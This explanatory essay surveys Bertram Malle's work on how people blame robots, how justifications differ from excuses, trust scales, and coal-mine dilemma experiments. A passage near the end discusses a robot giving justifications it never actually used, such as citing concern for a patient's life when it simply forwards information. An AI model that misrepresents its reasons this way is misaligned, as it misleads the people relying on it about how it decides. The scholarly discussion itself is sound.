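# Bertram Malle on robots that explain or justify breaking a norm

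## How blame works, and how a justification differs from an explanation

Researchers in human-robot interaction study how people perceive, use and judge robots. Some study moral questions, such as whether people blame a robot that breaks a social or moral rule, whether they go on trusting it, and what the robot might say to change their minds. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, has long studied how people explain and judge one another's behavior, and since 2014 he has also published on moral robots. With the psychologist Elizabeth Phillips, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and others, he argues that a robot that breaks one norm to keep a more important one should be able to justify itself.

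### Norms and norm conflicts

Malle and his co-authors define a norm as a directive to perform or not to perform an action in a given context. A norm holds within a community when enough members follow it and enough members demand that the others follow it. Voiklis and Malle (2017), in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, use these two conditions to distinguish norms from goals and habits. If colleagues all happen to eat at noon but nobody would reproach someone for eating later, eating at noon is a habit. A rule that everybody preaches but nobody follows isn't a norm either, because it fails the first condition. The definition doesn't specify how many members are "enough".

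Norms can conflict, so that keeping one means breaking another. An honest answer may be rude, for example, and being fair to everyone may mean being disloyal to a friend. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* that the usual solution is to keep the more important norm and break the less important one. Even the best available decision then breaks a norm, and the robot that makes it can still draw disapproval and lose trust. More careful programming would not remove the problem, because every option breaks some norm.

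Rosero and colleagues, including Phillips and Malle, call the norm that ordinarily applies the standing norm, and the norm for whose sake the agent breaks it the superseding norm. Their example is a remark about a friend's new haircut. Honesty is the standing norm, but the friend has been depressed lately, so the norm of supporting a friend's mental health supersedes it and the agent flatters the friend. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz (2015) describe norms as a hierarchy whose order changes slightly with each context. Two people could therefore hold both norms and still disagree about which comes first in a given case.

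### The path to blame

How a robot's words could affect blame depends on how people come to blame. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) treat blame as a judgment about an agent, distinct from reactions that often accompany it. People can be angry at the weather, and they can call an act wrong without saying why, but blame needs grounds, which the theory calls warrant. Someone who says a person deserves blame but cannot say why breaks a norm about blaming. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* (2022), by Malle and three co-authors, restates the theory around this demand for warrant. Blaming can harm the critic, the target and the community, so communities set standards of evidence for it.

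The core of the theory is the path model, a sequence of questions. When an observer notices an event that violates a norm, such as a dent in a car door, the observer first asks whether an agent caused it. If hail did, the owner may be upset but has nobody to blame. The norm must also apply to the agent, and the agent must be able to understand norms and adjust its behavior to them, which is why people don't blame infants. Whether a robot passes this test is an empirical question. Malle and Scheutz cite studies with imagined scenarios, and one with a real robot, in which people readily blamed the machine.

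Once the observer has identified an agent, they judge whether it acted intentionally. Intentional violations generally draw more blame, but Malle and colleagues' distinctive claim is that this judgment also determines what the observer considers next.

If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Selfish or vengeful reasons increase blame, while a wish to serve a greater good or a belief that one's life is in danger reduces it. Blame for an intentional act ranges from minimal if the act is well justified to maximal if it is unjustified.

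If the violation was unintentional, the agent had no reasons for it, so the observer considers instead whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so. The obligation often comes from a role, such as a driver's duty to watch for pedestrians. Capacity includes both the ability to foresee the event and the physical ability to stop it. An agent that had both the obligation and the capacity but did nothing can still draw heavy blame for an unintentional violation.

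Observers follow this order by default, but they skip steps when they already have the answer. Someone who hears about a school shooting, for example, doesn't need to ask about cause or intention. Guglielmo and Malle tested the default by giving people short reports of norm violations. In one version, participants could ask any question; in the other, they accepted or refused offers of particular kinds of information. In both versions, they sought information about causation first, then intention, and then, for intentional acts, reasons. The pattern held when participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse an offer. The results were less clear for unintentional events. People often asked about prevention, but also about background details and who else might have played a part.

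Critics have questioned the direction of the process. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replied to the 2014 article that the process may run both ways and in loops, with judgments of cause and thoughts about what might have happened influencing each other. An older line of research, associated with the psychologist Mark Alicke, holds that people often want to blame someone and distort the evidence to fit. Voiklis and Malle grant that strong emotion can produce premature accusations, but answer that other members of the community push back and demand grounds. Groups do this less for disliked outsiders, as Voiklis and Malle concede, and it is not obvious that anyone would do it for a robot.

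Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Mental states* and conclude that the weight of mental states in moral judgment varies between judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment, between kin and strangers, and between cultures. A defense that works by revealing the agent's reasons should presumably be less effective where reasons count for less. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that their theory yields no quantitative predictions and leaves open whether strong emotion can make people skip steps.

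### Where speech can change the outcome

Each step depends on information, so an accused agent can contest any of them. Malle and colleagues give the example of a driver who has hit the car in the next lane. The driver could say that the other car was in the blind spot, which denies the capacity to prevent the crash. Or the driver could say that the only alternative was to hit a little girl in the crosswalk, which concedes the intention and offers a reason for it. Malle and colleagues cite a study of complaints in which the people accused contested 95 percent of them to some degree.

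When a speaker says "I didn't mean to", the listener stops asking about the speaker's reasons and asks whether the speaker could and should have prevented what happened. The speaker then needs a further answer. Ice on the road may be enough if it made stopping impossible, but ignorance often isn't, because the listener can reply that the speaker should have known.

Malle and Scheutz illustrate the distinction between intentional and unintentional acts with a woman called Sharon, who takes a t-shirt out of a store without paying. When people are told only this, about 75 percent judge that she did it intentionally. If they also learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, her need gives her a reason for taking it, which removes the remaining doubt that she meant to. If they learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, they see the same act as an accident.

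Under the theory, blame depends on different questions for the two Sharons. The Sharon who needed a shirt is judged by whether the community accepts need as a justification for taking what belongs to the store. Need is irrelevant for the one who forgot, whose blame depends on whether she should and could have noticed what she was wearing. Most shoppers would say yes to both, so she probably still deserves a little blame. If she also says that she needed a shirt anyway, she weakens her excuse.

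Malle and Scheutz want robots to respect the same division. In their terms, a robot acts intentionally when it carries out an action as planned, and unintentionally when it departs from the plan, for example by causing collateral damage. It should give reasons to justify a planned violation and causes to excuse an unplanned one. If someone asked the robot about a deliberate choice, a list of causes would be the wrong kind of answer, even if the list were accurate.

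### Explanation, excuse and justification

An explanation is any account of why an agent acted. An excuse explains an unintentional violation by naming causes that reduce the agent's part in it. A justification explains an intentional violation and defends it by appealing to a norm that made the act appropriate.

Rosero and colleagues define a justification by that appeal to a norm, while the 2014 theory describes it as a socially acceptable reason. If the community rejects the appeal, it is a failed justification under the newer definition but not a justification under the older one. The newer definition suits experiments better because a researcher can write a justification into a robot's script without knowing in advance whether anyone will accept it.

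In an invented example, a care-home robot has agreed to keep residents' confidences. A resident named Tom tells it that he has stopped taking his heart medicine, and the robot tells his daughter. When Tom asks why, the robot could say, "I wanted her to know." This explanation is true, but it gives only the robot's goal. The robot could also say, "You could die without the medicine, and protecting your life matters more than keeping your secret." The act and the motive are the same either way, but only the second answer is a justification, because it names a superseding norm and sets it above the standing norm of confidentiality.

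The theory predicts that stating only the goal will do little to reduce blame. That answer confirms that the robot acted intentionally, which rules out an excuse. If Tom had suspected a software fault, he may now blame the robot more than before. The theory predicts that the justification will lower blame, but how much depends on Tom. He has to find the robot's belief about the danger reasonable, even if it is wrong, and agree that protecting his life matters more than his privacy here. A more serious violation needs a stronger norm to justify it.

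The difference between the two answers could still turn out small because, according to Malle and colleagues, observers weigh an agent's reasons whether or not the agent offers them in defense. Tom knows about his heart, so he may work out the danger himself, in which case the justification tells him nothing new. Even when people accept a justification, they may feel a twinge of disapproval at a wrong type of act done for a right reason. Malle and colleagues raise this possibility but do not claim to have shown it.

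All of this assumes that people revise blame after they have assigned it, which Monroe and Malle tested in experiments that the 2014 article describes. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take for an accident, and gave a first judgment of blame. Some then learned that Eric had a reason, so they had to reclassify the act as intentional. Others learned whether he could have prevented it, which required no reclassification. Participants who had to reclassify the act took longer to update their blame, among both students and community members. The delay remained in a follow-up that made reclassification far more common than the alternative, so surprise does not explain it.

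Those experiments measured speed, which is little guide to how far blame moves. A later article by Monroe and Malle (2019), which Brown University lists as *People systematically update moral judgments of blame*, supports the broader point that people revise blame systematically when they get new information. This evidence is encouraging for a robot that defends itself, but it is indirect. In the Eric experiments, the experimenter supplied the new facts and participants had no reason to doubt them, whereas a justification comes from the accused, whom people may have reason to doubt.

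### Measuring what a violation does to trust

Blame concerns what an agent has done and trust concerns what it will do, so a person can forgive a robot and still not rely on it. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) measure trust by breaking it down into expectations about an agent's qualities. For example, a person may trust a surgeon's skill but doubt the surgeon's honesty.

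They had expected two dimensions, one for ability and one for moral character. But when participants rated how close 62 words were to each dimension, the ratings fell into four groups. Ullman then asked 92 people to sort 41 trust-related terms into two to six groups of their own. Although fewer groups would have meant less work, 74 percent made four or more, and the labels they chose pointed to a fifth dimension, benevolence. The current version of the questionnaire has four items for each dimension, and *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists them all.

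| Broad factor | Dimension | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance trust | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral trust | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral trust | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

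For every item a respondent can also tick "Does Not Fit," which spares people from rating the integrity of, say, a vacuum cleaner.

A moral violation may damage one dimension of trust more than another because it provides much more evidence about some qualities than about others. Tom's robot passed on his secret competently, so he has reason to doubt that it keeps its word but no reason to doubt its skill. His view of its benevolence could even rise if he believes that it acted for his sake. A justification might then repair his opinion of the robot's principles without making him more willing to confide in it again, and a single question about trust would not distinguish these changes.

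Real judgments may not separate this neatly. Malle and Ullman report that the five subscales correlate highly, often above .50, and that statistical analysis of actual ratings usually finds just the two broad factors. As counterevidence, they cite the final study of Ullman's dissertation, in which information about an agent's kindness changed scores on the benevolence scale more than scores on the others. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises the separate concern that the scale may not perform as well when people face a machine, because participants in the validation work read sentences about what a robot did.

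*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes an experiment at the University of Southern Denmark in which 24 people interacted in person with a small humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. They filled in the Malle-Ullman questionnaire after each stage. After the robot violated their trust, moral trust fell clearly (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The direction of these results fits the theory, but the researchers had to discard ten participants because of technical faults, and with fourteen left, a p-value of 0.07 is poor evidence that performance trust held steady.

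## Why Malle makes moral communication part of a robot's moral competence

Malle treats the ability to answer blame as one part of moral competence, his term for the capacities that people expect of one another in moral life. Since 2014 he and Scheutz, of Tufts University, have asked what a robot would need to be morally competent. *Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014) describes an imaginary care robot, Rob, that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. Rob must keep the patient's pain as low as possible, and it must get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. Rob knows that the drug would be harmless, but the wireless connection is down and it cannot reach the supervisor, so it will break an obligation whether or not it gives the drug.

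### From four components to five elements

In 2015 Malle and Scheutz listed five elements of moral competence, all of which Rob needs that morning. It needs norms, here the duty to relieve pain and the duty to ask first. It needs a moral vocabulary, with concepts such as "permissible" and "forbidden", to represent those norms and talk about them. Moral cognition and affect would let it recognize a violation and anticipate how people will feel about it. It needs moral decision making and action to choose between the two duties, and moral communication to talk to the supervisor afterwards.

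Malle and Scheutz don't think "affect" requires building a special "caring state" into a robot. They expect people to look for behavior associated with caring, such as paying attention and helping, and to give that behavior more weight than the internal structure that produces it.

The list of elements that make up moral competence has had three versions. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, put norms and the language for discussing them in a single component. The 2015 paper separated the two. In *Learning How to Behave*, a handbook chapter from 2019, Malle and Scheutz sorted the five elements into two constituents and three activities.

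| 2014: four components | 2015: five elements | 2019: constituents and activities |
|---|---|---|
| Norms, with the language and concepts to communicate about them | Norms | Norms (constituent) |
| | Moral vocabulary | Moral vocabulary (constituent) |
| Moral cognition and affect | Moral cognition and affect | Moral judgment (activity) |
| Moral decision making and action | Moral decision making and action | Moral action (activity) |
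| Moral communication | Moral communication | Moral communication (activity) |

The 2019 version also says that all three activities require norms, whereas a robot needs moral vocabulary mainly to communicate. Communication includes expressing judgments of other people's violations and explaining one's own, whether to justify them, apologize or declare an intention to do better. Malle and Scheutz thought robots at the time had rudimentary moral competence at best.

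### The argument from social regulation

Malle and Scheutz include communication in moral competence because they think morality's most important social function is to let people regulate one another's behavior. An agent could judge every case correctly and always act well, yet not contribute to this because it never told anyone its conclusions. For example, if a robot on a rescue team notices that a colleague has skipped a safety check, it has to say so before its judgment can affect what the colleague does.

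But Malle and Scheutz don't want robots to criticize freely. They expect people to regard robots as low in status, and those with low status are not always free to voice moral criticism. A robot would need to know the norms of blaming and sometimes keep quiet, though not when safety was at risk. In a military or police team, it might have to earn the others' trust before they let it enforce norms.

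The argument supports criticizing others more directly than it supports defending oneself. A justification can still help with regulation, because the critic can use it to judge whether anything needs correcting. If Rob gives the painkiller and explains why, the supervisor may decide that Rob did the right thing, or that Rob ranks its duties wrongly and needs new instructions. Without the explanation, she knows only that Rob broke a rule.

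Jackson and Williams, in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, also require moral communication, but for a different reason. Laypeople naturally perceive a robot as a social and moral agent because it talks and behaves socially, so badly chosen words from it could damage the human system of norms. Their argument applies even to a robot that nobody wants as a moral critic.

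### Is communication really required?

Communication is required for mutual regulation, but Malle and Scheutz's 2015 paper allows for partial moral competence without it. Without communicating, Rob could still weigh the patient's pain against the need for permission and choose well, and the patient would be better off.

They also do not make communication necessary for being treated as a moral agent, by which they mean having some rights and obligations and being a target of blame. They suggest that people will treat a robot this way if it appears to have norms, moral vocabulary and at least one of the other three elements. A robot that appears to have norms and moral vocabulary could therefore qualify by making good decisions, without communicating. In practice, it may be hard for a silent robot to qualify, since people have few ways of discovering its moral vocabulary unless it uses some.

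If a robot met the condition but couldn't explain itself, people would blame it and it couldn't reply. This is arguably a better reason to build in communication than any definition of competence. A supervisor could instead read a log of Rob's decisions, or the manufacturer could answer complaints, but neither would help a patient who wants to know at the bedside why Rob is withholding the drug.

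The 2015 condition is a prediction about how people will behave, so experiments can test it. In an interview with Brown University (2014), Malle said that once his collaborators had a prototype, his group would test whether people found its explanations convincing and whether they would put their loved ones in its care.

### What a robot needs in order to justify itself

A robot that defends its conduct must first determine whether it acted intentionally, since people expect reasons for an intentional act and causes for an accident. To do this, it needs a record of its plan as well as its movements. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) gives the example of a robot that drops an object. Its grip may have failed, or it may have wrongly believed that a user told it to drop the object. The two events can look the same to an observer, and the robot can distinguish them only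 by comparing what happened with its plan.

The robot must also know which norm it ranked higher. Scheutz and Malle write Rob's problem in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is possible that", an agent faces a dilemma when three statements are true:

O(A), O(B) and ¬◇(A ∧ B)

The agent ought to do A, ought to do B, and cannot do both. For Rob, A is giving the drug and B is not giving it. The formulas describe the conflict but don't resolve it, because they don't rank one obligation above the other.

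Scheutz and Malle suggest that Rob might escape through the principle that "ought" implies "can". Rob cannot obtain permission, so it has no obligation to obtain it, and it could then also drop the rule against giving the drug without permission. The second step is doubtful, because Rob is able to withhold the drug. Rob would also be telling the supervisor that the rule had lapsed, which is different from justifying a violation. To justify giving the drug, Rob would have to concede that the rule applied and say that relieving the pain mattered more.

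Their early software came closer to a justification in this sense. They modified the part of their robot architecture that carries out actions so that it checks each step against a list of impermissible actions. If a step is on the list, the program looks for a permissible alternative. If it finds none, it uses a moral reasoning component, if there is one, to determine whether not performing the action would be morally worse. If so, the robot performs the action, which stays on the list. The program also records where it looked for alternatives and proposed an override, which is much of what Rob would need to explain itself later.

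Finally, the robot must compare what it did with what it could have done. Malle and Scheutz discuss such comparisons for accidents, but justifying a deliberate choice requires them too, because "I had to" is convincing only if the alternatives were worse. They thought simulating alternative courses of events might be feasible, but extremely challenging unless designers narrowed the range of causes and norms the robot had to consider.

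### An early algorithm for justifications

In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) built a program that does some of this in a very small world. A robot goes shopping for its owner, who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It could walk out without paying. Its two rules are to bring home everything its owner wants and not to shoplift, and the second has higher priority.

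The program takes as input a model of the shop, the rules with their priorities, and a question from the user. Kasenberg and colleagues write the rules in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. For each object o, the rule against shoplifting reads:

G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

In words, it is never the case that the robot leaves while holding an object that it has not bought. The other rule is F(leave ∧ holding(o)), which tells the robot to leave with the object in hand. The program counts how many objects violate each rule under each possible plan. Five plans show how this works:

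| Plan | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy one item and steal the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |

The robot compares plans on the higher-priority rule first and uses the lower one only to break ties. So it rejects stealing and prefers buying one item to buying none. When rules have the same priority, the robot multiplies each rule's violation count by a weight and adds the results. If the two shopping rules had equal priority and equal weight, buying one item and stealing the other would score the same as buying one honestly, and the robot would have no basis for choosing between them. Separate priorities rule out such trades however large the numbers get. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, nobody may kill a party guest to avoid forgetting the guest's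 name, no matter how many times they would otherwise forget it.

The user can ask which rules the robot follows, what it did and which rules it broke. The user can also ask why, and the program checks whether the question rests on a false assumption. For example, if someone asks why the robot bought nothing, it answers that it bought the glasses. If no other outcome was possible, the robot says so. Otherwise, the program finds the best plan that would have changed the outcome and compares it with the plan the robot followed.

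Two of the resulting answers show the difference between a justification and a mere choice. When the user asks why it didn't leave with everything, the robot replies that it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules." If pressed, it describes the theft involved and says that stealing the glasses is worse than leaving the watch behind. When asked why it bought the glasses, it admits that it could have avoided this without breaking a more important rule. It doesn't need to justify that choice, because the watch would have done equally well.

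Kasenberg and colleagues tested the answers on 89 people recruited online, who read transcripts of such conversations. They compared the program's answers with vague ones that did not spell out the rules, and with ones that gave the same content in barely translated logic. People found the program's answers easier to understand than either alternative, and said they better understood how the robot made decisions. The program's answers also led to more trust than the logic-heavy ones, but the difference from the vague ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.060), although Kasenberg and colleagues count their prediction about trust as confirmed. The comparison with the vague answers is more interesting for Malle's claim, because it tests whether naming the norms does more than alluding to them. The study did not measure blame.

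The program also avoids much of the problem by assuming a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one possible result and the robot knows every result in advance. Such a robot never has an accident, so it never has to distinguish accidents from intended acts or excuse anything. Kasenberg and colleagues left open how a robot should explain a bad outcome that happened by chance. Even within the shop, the program can explain little about causes. It can report that buying both items was impossible but not that the money ran out.

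The ranking of the rules also comes from outside the robot. Few people would dispute that not stealing matters more than completing an errand, so the robot only needs to state that order. Rob would have a harder time, since a supervisor could reasonably think that permission matters more. A robot that had only a priority number could repeat its ranking but couldn't give reasons for it.

### Must a justification be the robot's real reason?

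Today's language models can produce far more fluent justifications than the 2019 program, which filled in sentence templates. But the program had the advantage that its answers came from the same rules and comparisons that had determined its behavior. Scheutz and Malle wrote in 2014 that people likewise base the justifications they give others on the reasons they use in deciding.

Arnold and colleagues argue that a social robot's explanations must accurately represent how it operates, and that citing a norm that played no part in the decision is "crass and manipulative." Their example is a robot that says it was only trying to help, although nothing in its design represents helping. They distinguish explaining an action by reference to norms from justifying it, because justifications alone could encourage designers to rationalize whatever the robot does. In their system, an accurate explanation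 can still serve as a justification, since the robot actually chose its plan because the alternatives were worse.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, take nearly the opposite view of algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a donated kidney. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, from normative reasons, which count in favor of the act. They argue that a justification needs only normative reasons, and compare it to an appeal in court. The appeals judge examines the reasons the trial judge gave and does not ask whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favors the police. By the same logic, an algorithm's decision can be justified even if nobody can explain how the algorithm reached it.

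The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they are evaluating different things. Babic and colleagues ask whether a decision is acceptable, while blame in Malle's theory falls on an agent and depends on that agent's reasons. Suppose the care-home robot that told Tom's daughter about his heart medicine was set to forward everything to whoever pays the bill. The danger to Tom's life would still be a good reason for telling her. But if the robot gave that as its own reason, it would mislead Tom about how it decides what to share, and he would wrongly expect it to keep his harmless secrets.

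Babic and colleagues acknowledge that people want to know one another's motives to decide whom to trust in future, but they think it is a mistake to extend this to machines, which generally have no readily discernible motives. They also admit an exception to the court analogy, since evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter. They hold that people should generally give the justifications, so their view gives little support to a robot that recites good reasons it never used. The manufacturer could tell Tom that the disclosure was right without pretending that concern for his life had caused it.

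Whether a robot can meet the stricter standard depends on how it makes decisions. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, can offer no justification except the uninformative one that it maximized the reward. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose adding a module that derives the agent's obligations from an ordered set of normative reasons, which a "moral judge" corrects case by case. Such an agent could then justify its actions by giving the reasons that guided them.

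*Black Box Deployed* (2025) recommends a lower standard for language models. It argues that Malle and Scheutz's approach puts too much weight on inner capacities these models lack, such as principled deliberation, and that before deployment a system need only behave acceptably, respond to correction and offer a functional justification. That may be a workable test of whether a system is safe to use, but it doesn't help Tom predict what the robot will do with his next secret.

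### The objection that nobody should blame a robot

All of this assumes that blaming a robot makes sense. Babushkina (2020), in *Robots to Blame?*, argues that it does not, because it fails to meet the rational constraints on blame and on related practices such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. She also argues that blaming robots is morally wrong in itself. If she is right, a robot that justifies itself is responding to blame that nobody should have placed on it, and may encourage people to blame robots more.

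There is also a practical worry that blaming robots might shift blame away from owners, users and designers. The University of Zurich called people's readiness to blame robots disconcerting for this reason in *New Publication*, its announcement of a paper by Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart. A robot that argues its own case well could make this worse. The shopping robot talks about "more important rules" as if it had weighed them itself, but a person set the priorities.

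One possible reply starts from Malle and Scheutz's view that morality serves mainly to regulate behavior. If blame is a means to that end, it works whenever the target learns from it and changes, regardless of what the target feels. By the same reasoning, blaming a robot that cannot learn is pointless, and the complaint should go to the people who built or deployed it. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, develops a similar idea called "machine guilt", an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations after a mistake, much as guilt does in people.

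The reply explains why blaming a robot could be useful, but not why the robot would deserve it. It therefore doesn't answer the objection that blaming robots is wrong in itself. In *Blame the Robot*, Kropf, Spöck and Werner (2026) look for a middle way, arguing that care robots are suitable targets of "thin blame" without being moral agents. A critic could still ask why this should be called blame if simply correcting the robot would be enough. The system that Arnold and colleagues describe already accepts such corrections. A user can tell the robot that it must or need not do something, or ask how it would have acted under a different rule and then make the change permanent.

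But if robots do learn from blame, they have more need to justify their actions. Suppose the supervisor finds out about the painkiller and reproaches Rob, and Rob simply learns not to do it again. The next time the connection fails, Rob will leave the patient in pain. If Rob can say that it tried repeatedly to call and put relieving severe pain above the rule about permission, the supervisor can withdraw the reproach or tell Rob that the rule comes first.

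## Experiments by Malle and colleagues on blame, approval and justification

Most people assign blame to a robot when an experimenter asks them to. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, put the share at about two thirds, both for a robot that committed a mild violation during a social interaction and for robots in life-and-death dilemmas. The other third reject the question, commenting that a robot has no moral compass or conscious thought, or that it only follows its programs, so the blame belongs to the people who wrote them.

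The researchers ask all participants to explain their ratings, then search the explanations for comments that it makes no sense to blame a robot. This matters for the averages because people who think so often set the blame scale to zero, which looks the same in the data as forgiveness.

Far fewer people object to judging what a robot may do than to blaming it. In the second of the 2021 experiments, fewer than 5 percent rejected the robot as a target of judgment when they explained whether its action was permissible, compared with 18 percent when they explained their blame. Komatsu and colleagues had expected this difference. People can apply norms to a robot if it can follow rules, but blaming it for a decision assumes that it can weigh conflicting reasons and choose. A sizable minority might therefore think that a robot's justification comes from the wrong party, because the programmers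 made the choice and should be the ones to give reasons for it.

### The coal-mine dilemma

Most of the group's evidence on blame comes from variants of one story, adapted from the trolley problem. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is inspecting the rail system in a coal mine when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill them. Switching it to a side rail would save the four but kill a miner working there. Some participants then read that the agent switched the train, and others read that the agent decided not to.

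In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues used the story in two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the human repairman to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for not doing so. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the repairman too, yet blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. Scheutz and Malle give figures from the second experiment in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*. The repairman's sacrifice was called morally wrong by 49 percent, and his inaction by 15 percent. For the robot, the figures were 13 percent for the sacrifice and 30 percent for inaction.

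Readers may picture very different machines when they read "state-of-the-art repair robot", so in a follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) added drawings of four agents: a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot and a stationary AI. In the first experiment, with 633 people, participants blamed the human repairman, the humanoid robot and the AI more for acting than for holding back. The pattern of blame differed only for the mechanical robot. Malle and colleagues tentatively concluded that a human-like appearance encourages people to treat a robot as they would a person.

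The evidence for that conclusion is weak. When Malle and colleagues compared the two robots directly, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The second experiment, the largest with 941 people, did not replicate even the basic difference between the human and the mechanical robot. Participants blamed the human 18.1 points more for acting than for holding back, and the robot 13.4 points more. The difference reappeared in the third experiment, with 423 people, but fell just short of significance for the illustrated mechanical robot (p = 0.08). Malle and colleagues reported the failed replication in detail and pointed out that a small effect will sometimes fail to appear.

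The effect also depends on wording. In the first 2016 experiment it disappeared when participants read that the agent would "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of switching it to the side rail. The same phrase appeared in an experiment with 199 people that Scheutz and Malle describe in an early draft of their chapter on machines that take lives. In that experiment, the single miner's death was the means of slowing the train and not a side effect. Participants blamed acting (41.6) more than not acting (21.5), with no difference between human and robot. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people judge humans and robots alike when the killing is instrumental, but the phrase alone could have removed the difference.

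Komatsu and colleagues tested the dilemma in Japan. In their first experiment, they analyzed the answers of 503 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing service. In the second, they compared Japanese students with Americans recruited online, using a variant in which the agent can stop the train only by opening a chute that drops a worker to his death. The table gives mean blame in those experiments and the earlier ones that found a difference. Higher numbers mean more blame.

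| Experiment | Human acts | Human holds back | Robot acts | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015, second experiment | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Malle and colleagues, 2016, first experiment (mechanical robot, neutral wording) | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and colleagues, 2016, third experiment (mechanical robot, with pictures) | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, 2021, first experiment (Japan) | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
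| Komatsu and colleagues, 2021, second experiment (Japan and US) | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In every row, people blamed the robot that held back more than the human who did the same, by 4 to 17 points. In 2015 and 2016 they blamed the robot much less than the human for making the sacrifice, but in 2021 they blamed the two about equally. Komatsu and colleagues cite a summary by Scheutz and Malle of studies with more than 3,000 Americans, in which blame for robots and humans differed only when the agent held back. The average effect size was 0.25, which is small by the usual standards of psychology.

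In the 2021 comparison, the difference was weaker in the American half than in the Japanese half, and the American difference was not significant on its own. Komatsu and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller sample. They also analyzed participants who had said that intervening was permissible and then learned that the agent had not intervened. This group blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human, in both countries. Komatsu and colleagues take this group to have seen inaction as a norm violation, although someone can think an action is permitted without thinking it is required.

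The claim in the 2015 paper's subtitle, that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots, has not held up well. In the chute story, 54.8 percent of Americans would permit the robot to intervene and 56.8 percent would permit the human. Komatsu and colleagues mention later replications of the original American study that also found no difference in norms. Only the Japanese participants were clearly more permissive toward the robot, with 50.6 percent permitting it to intervene against 39.7 percent for the human. So at least for Americans, the extra blame for a robot's inaction does not seem to come from a stricter rule. Malle, Scheutz and five co-authors returned to the subject in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), which Brown University lists as an article in the journal Cognition.

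### Which decisions a robot would have to defend

If people hold the two agents to the same norm, they must be treating them differently in some other way. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that the human may be the special case. People understand why a repairman would be unwilling to kill someone, so they blame him less, and they may not understand a robot's refusal in the same way. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, found something similar with a dilemma about a lethal military strike. People less readily saw artificial agents as part of social structures, so they explained and justified the agents' actions differently.

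This fits the path model of blame. In the story, the agent decides what to do, so the act is intentional and the observer considers the agent's reasons. But the story doesn't include those reasons, so participants have to supply them. If they can do this easily for a human but only with difficulty for a robot, a robot that does not intervene has more to gain from explaining itself than a person does. It could say that the man on the side rail would be in no danger unless it acted, and that it is not allowed to kill one person to rescue others.

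Whether that would work depends on why people are lenient with the repairman. They may think he was following a norm against killing, in which case the robot can state the same norm. Or they may sympathize with a man who could not bring himself to throw the switch. A robot can't honestly claim that kind of distress, and a statement about norms may be a poor substitute.

In practice, a robot would need to account for what it did not do as well as for what it did. The dilemma studies suggest that people might blame Rob, the care robot that cannot reach its supervisor, for withholding the painkiller, even though it would be following the rule about permission. They might be more willing to give a human nurse who waited for permission the benefit of the doubt.

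In the second 2021 experiment, people blamed the robot more for opening the chute (42.4 points) than for leaving it shut (23.7). The robot needs a defense in both cases, but for inaction it seems to start from a worse position than a human would. These results all come from online stories about killing one person to save four, and they may not apply to a robot that declines to pass on a message.

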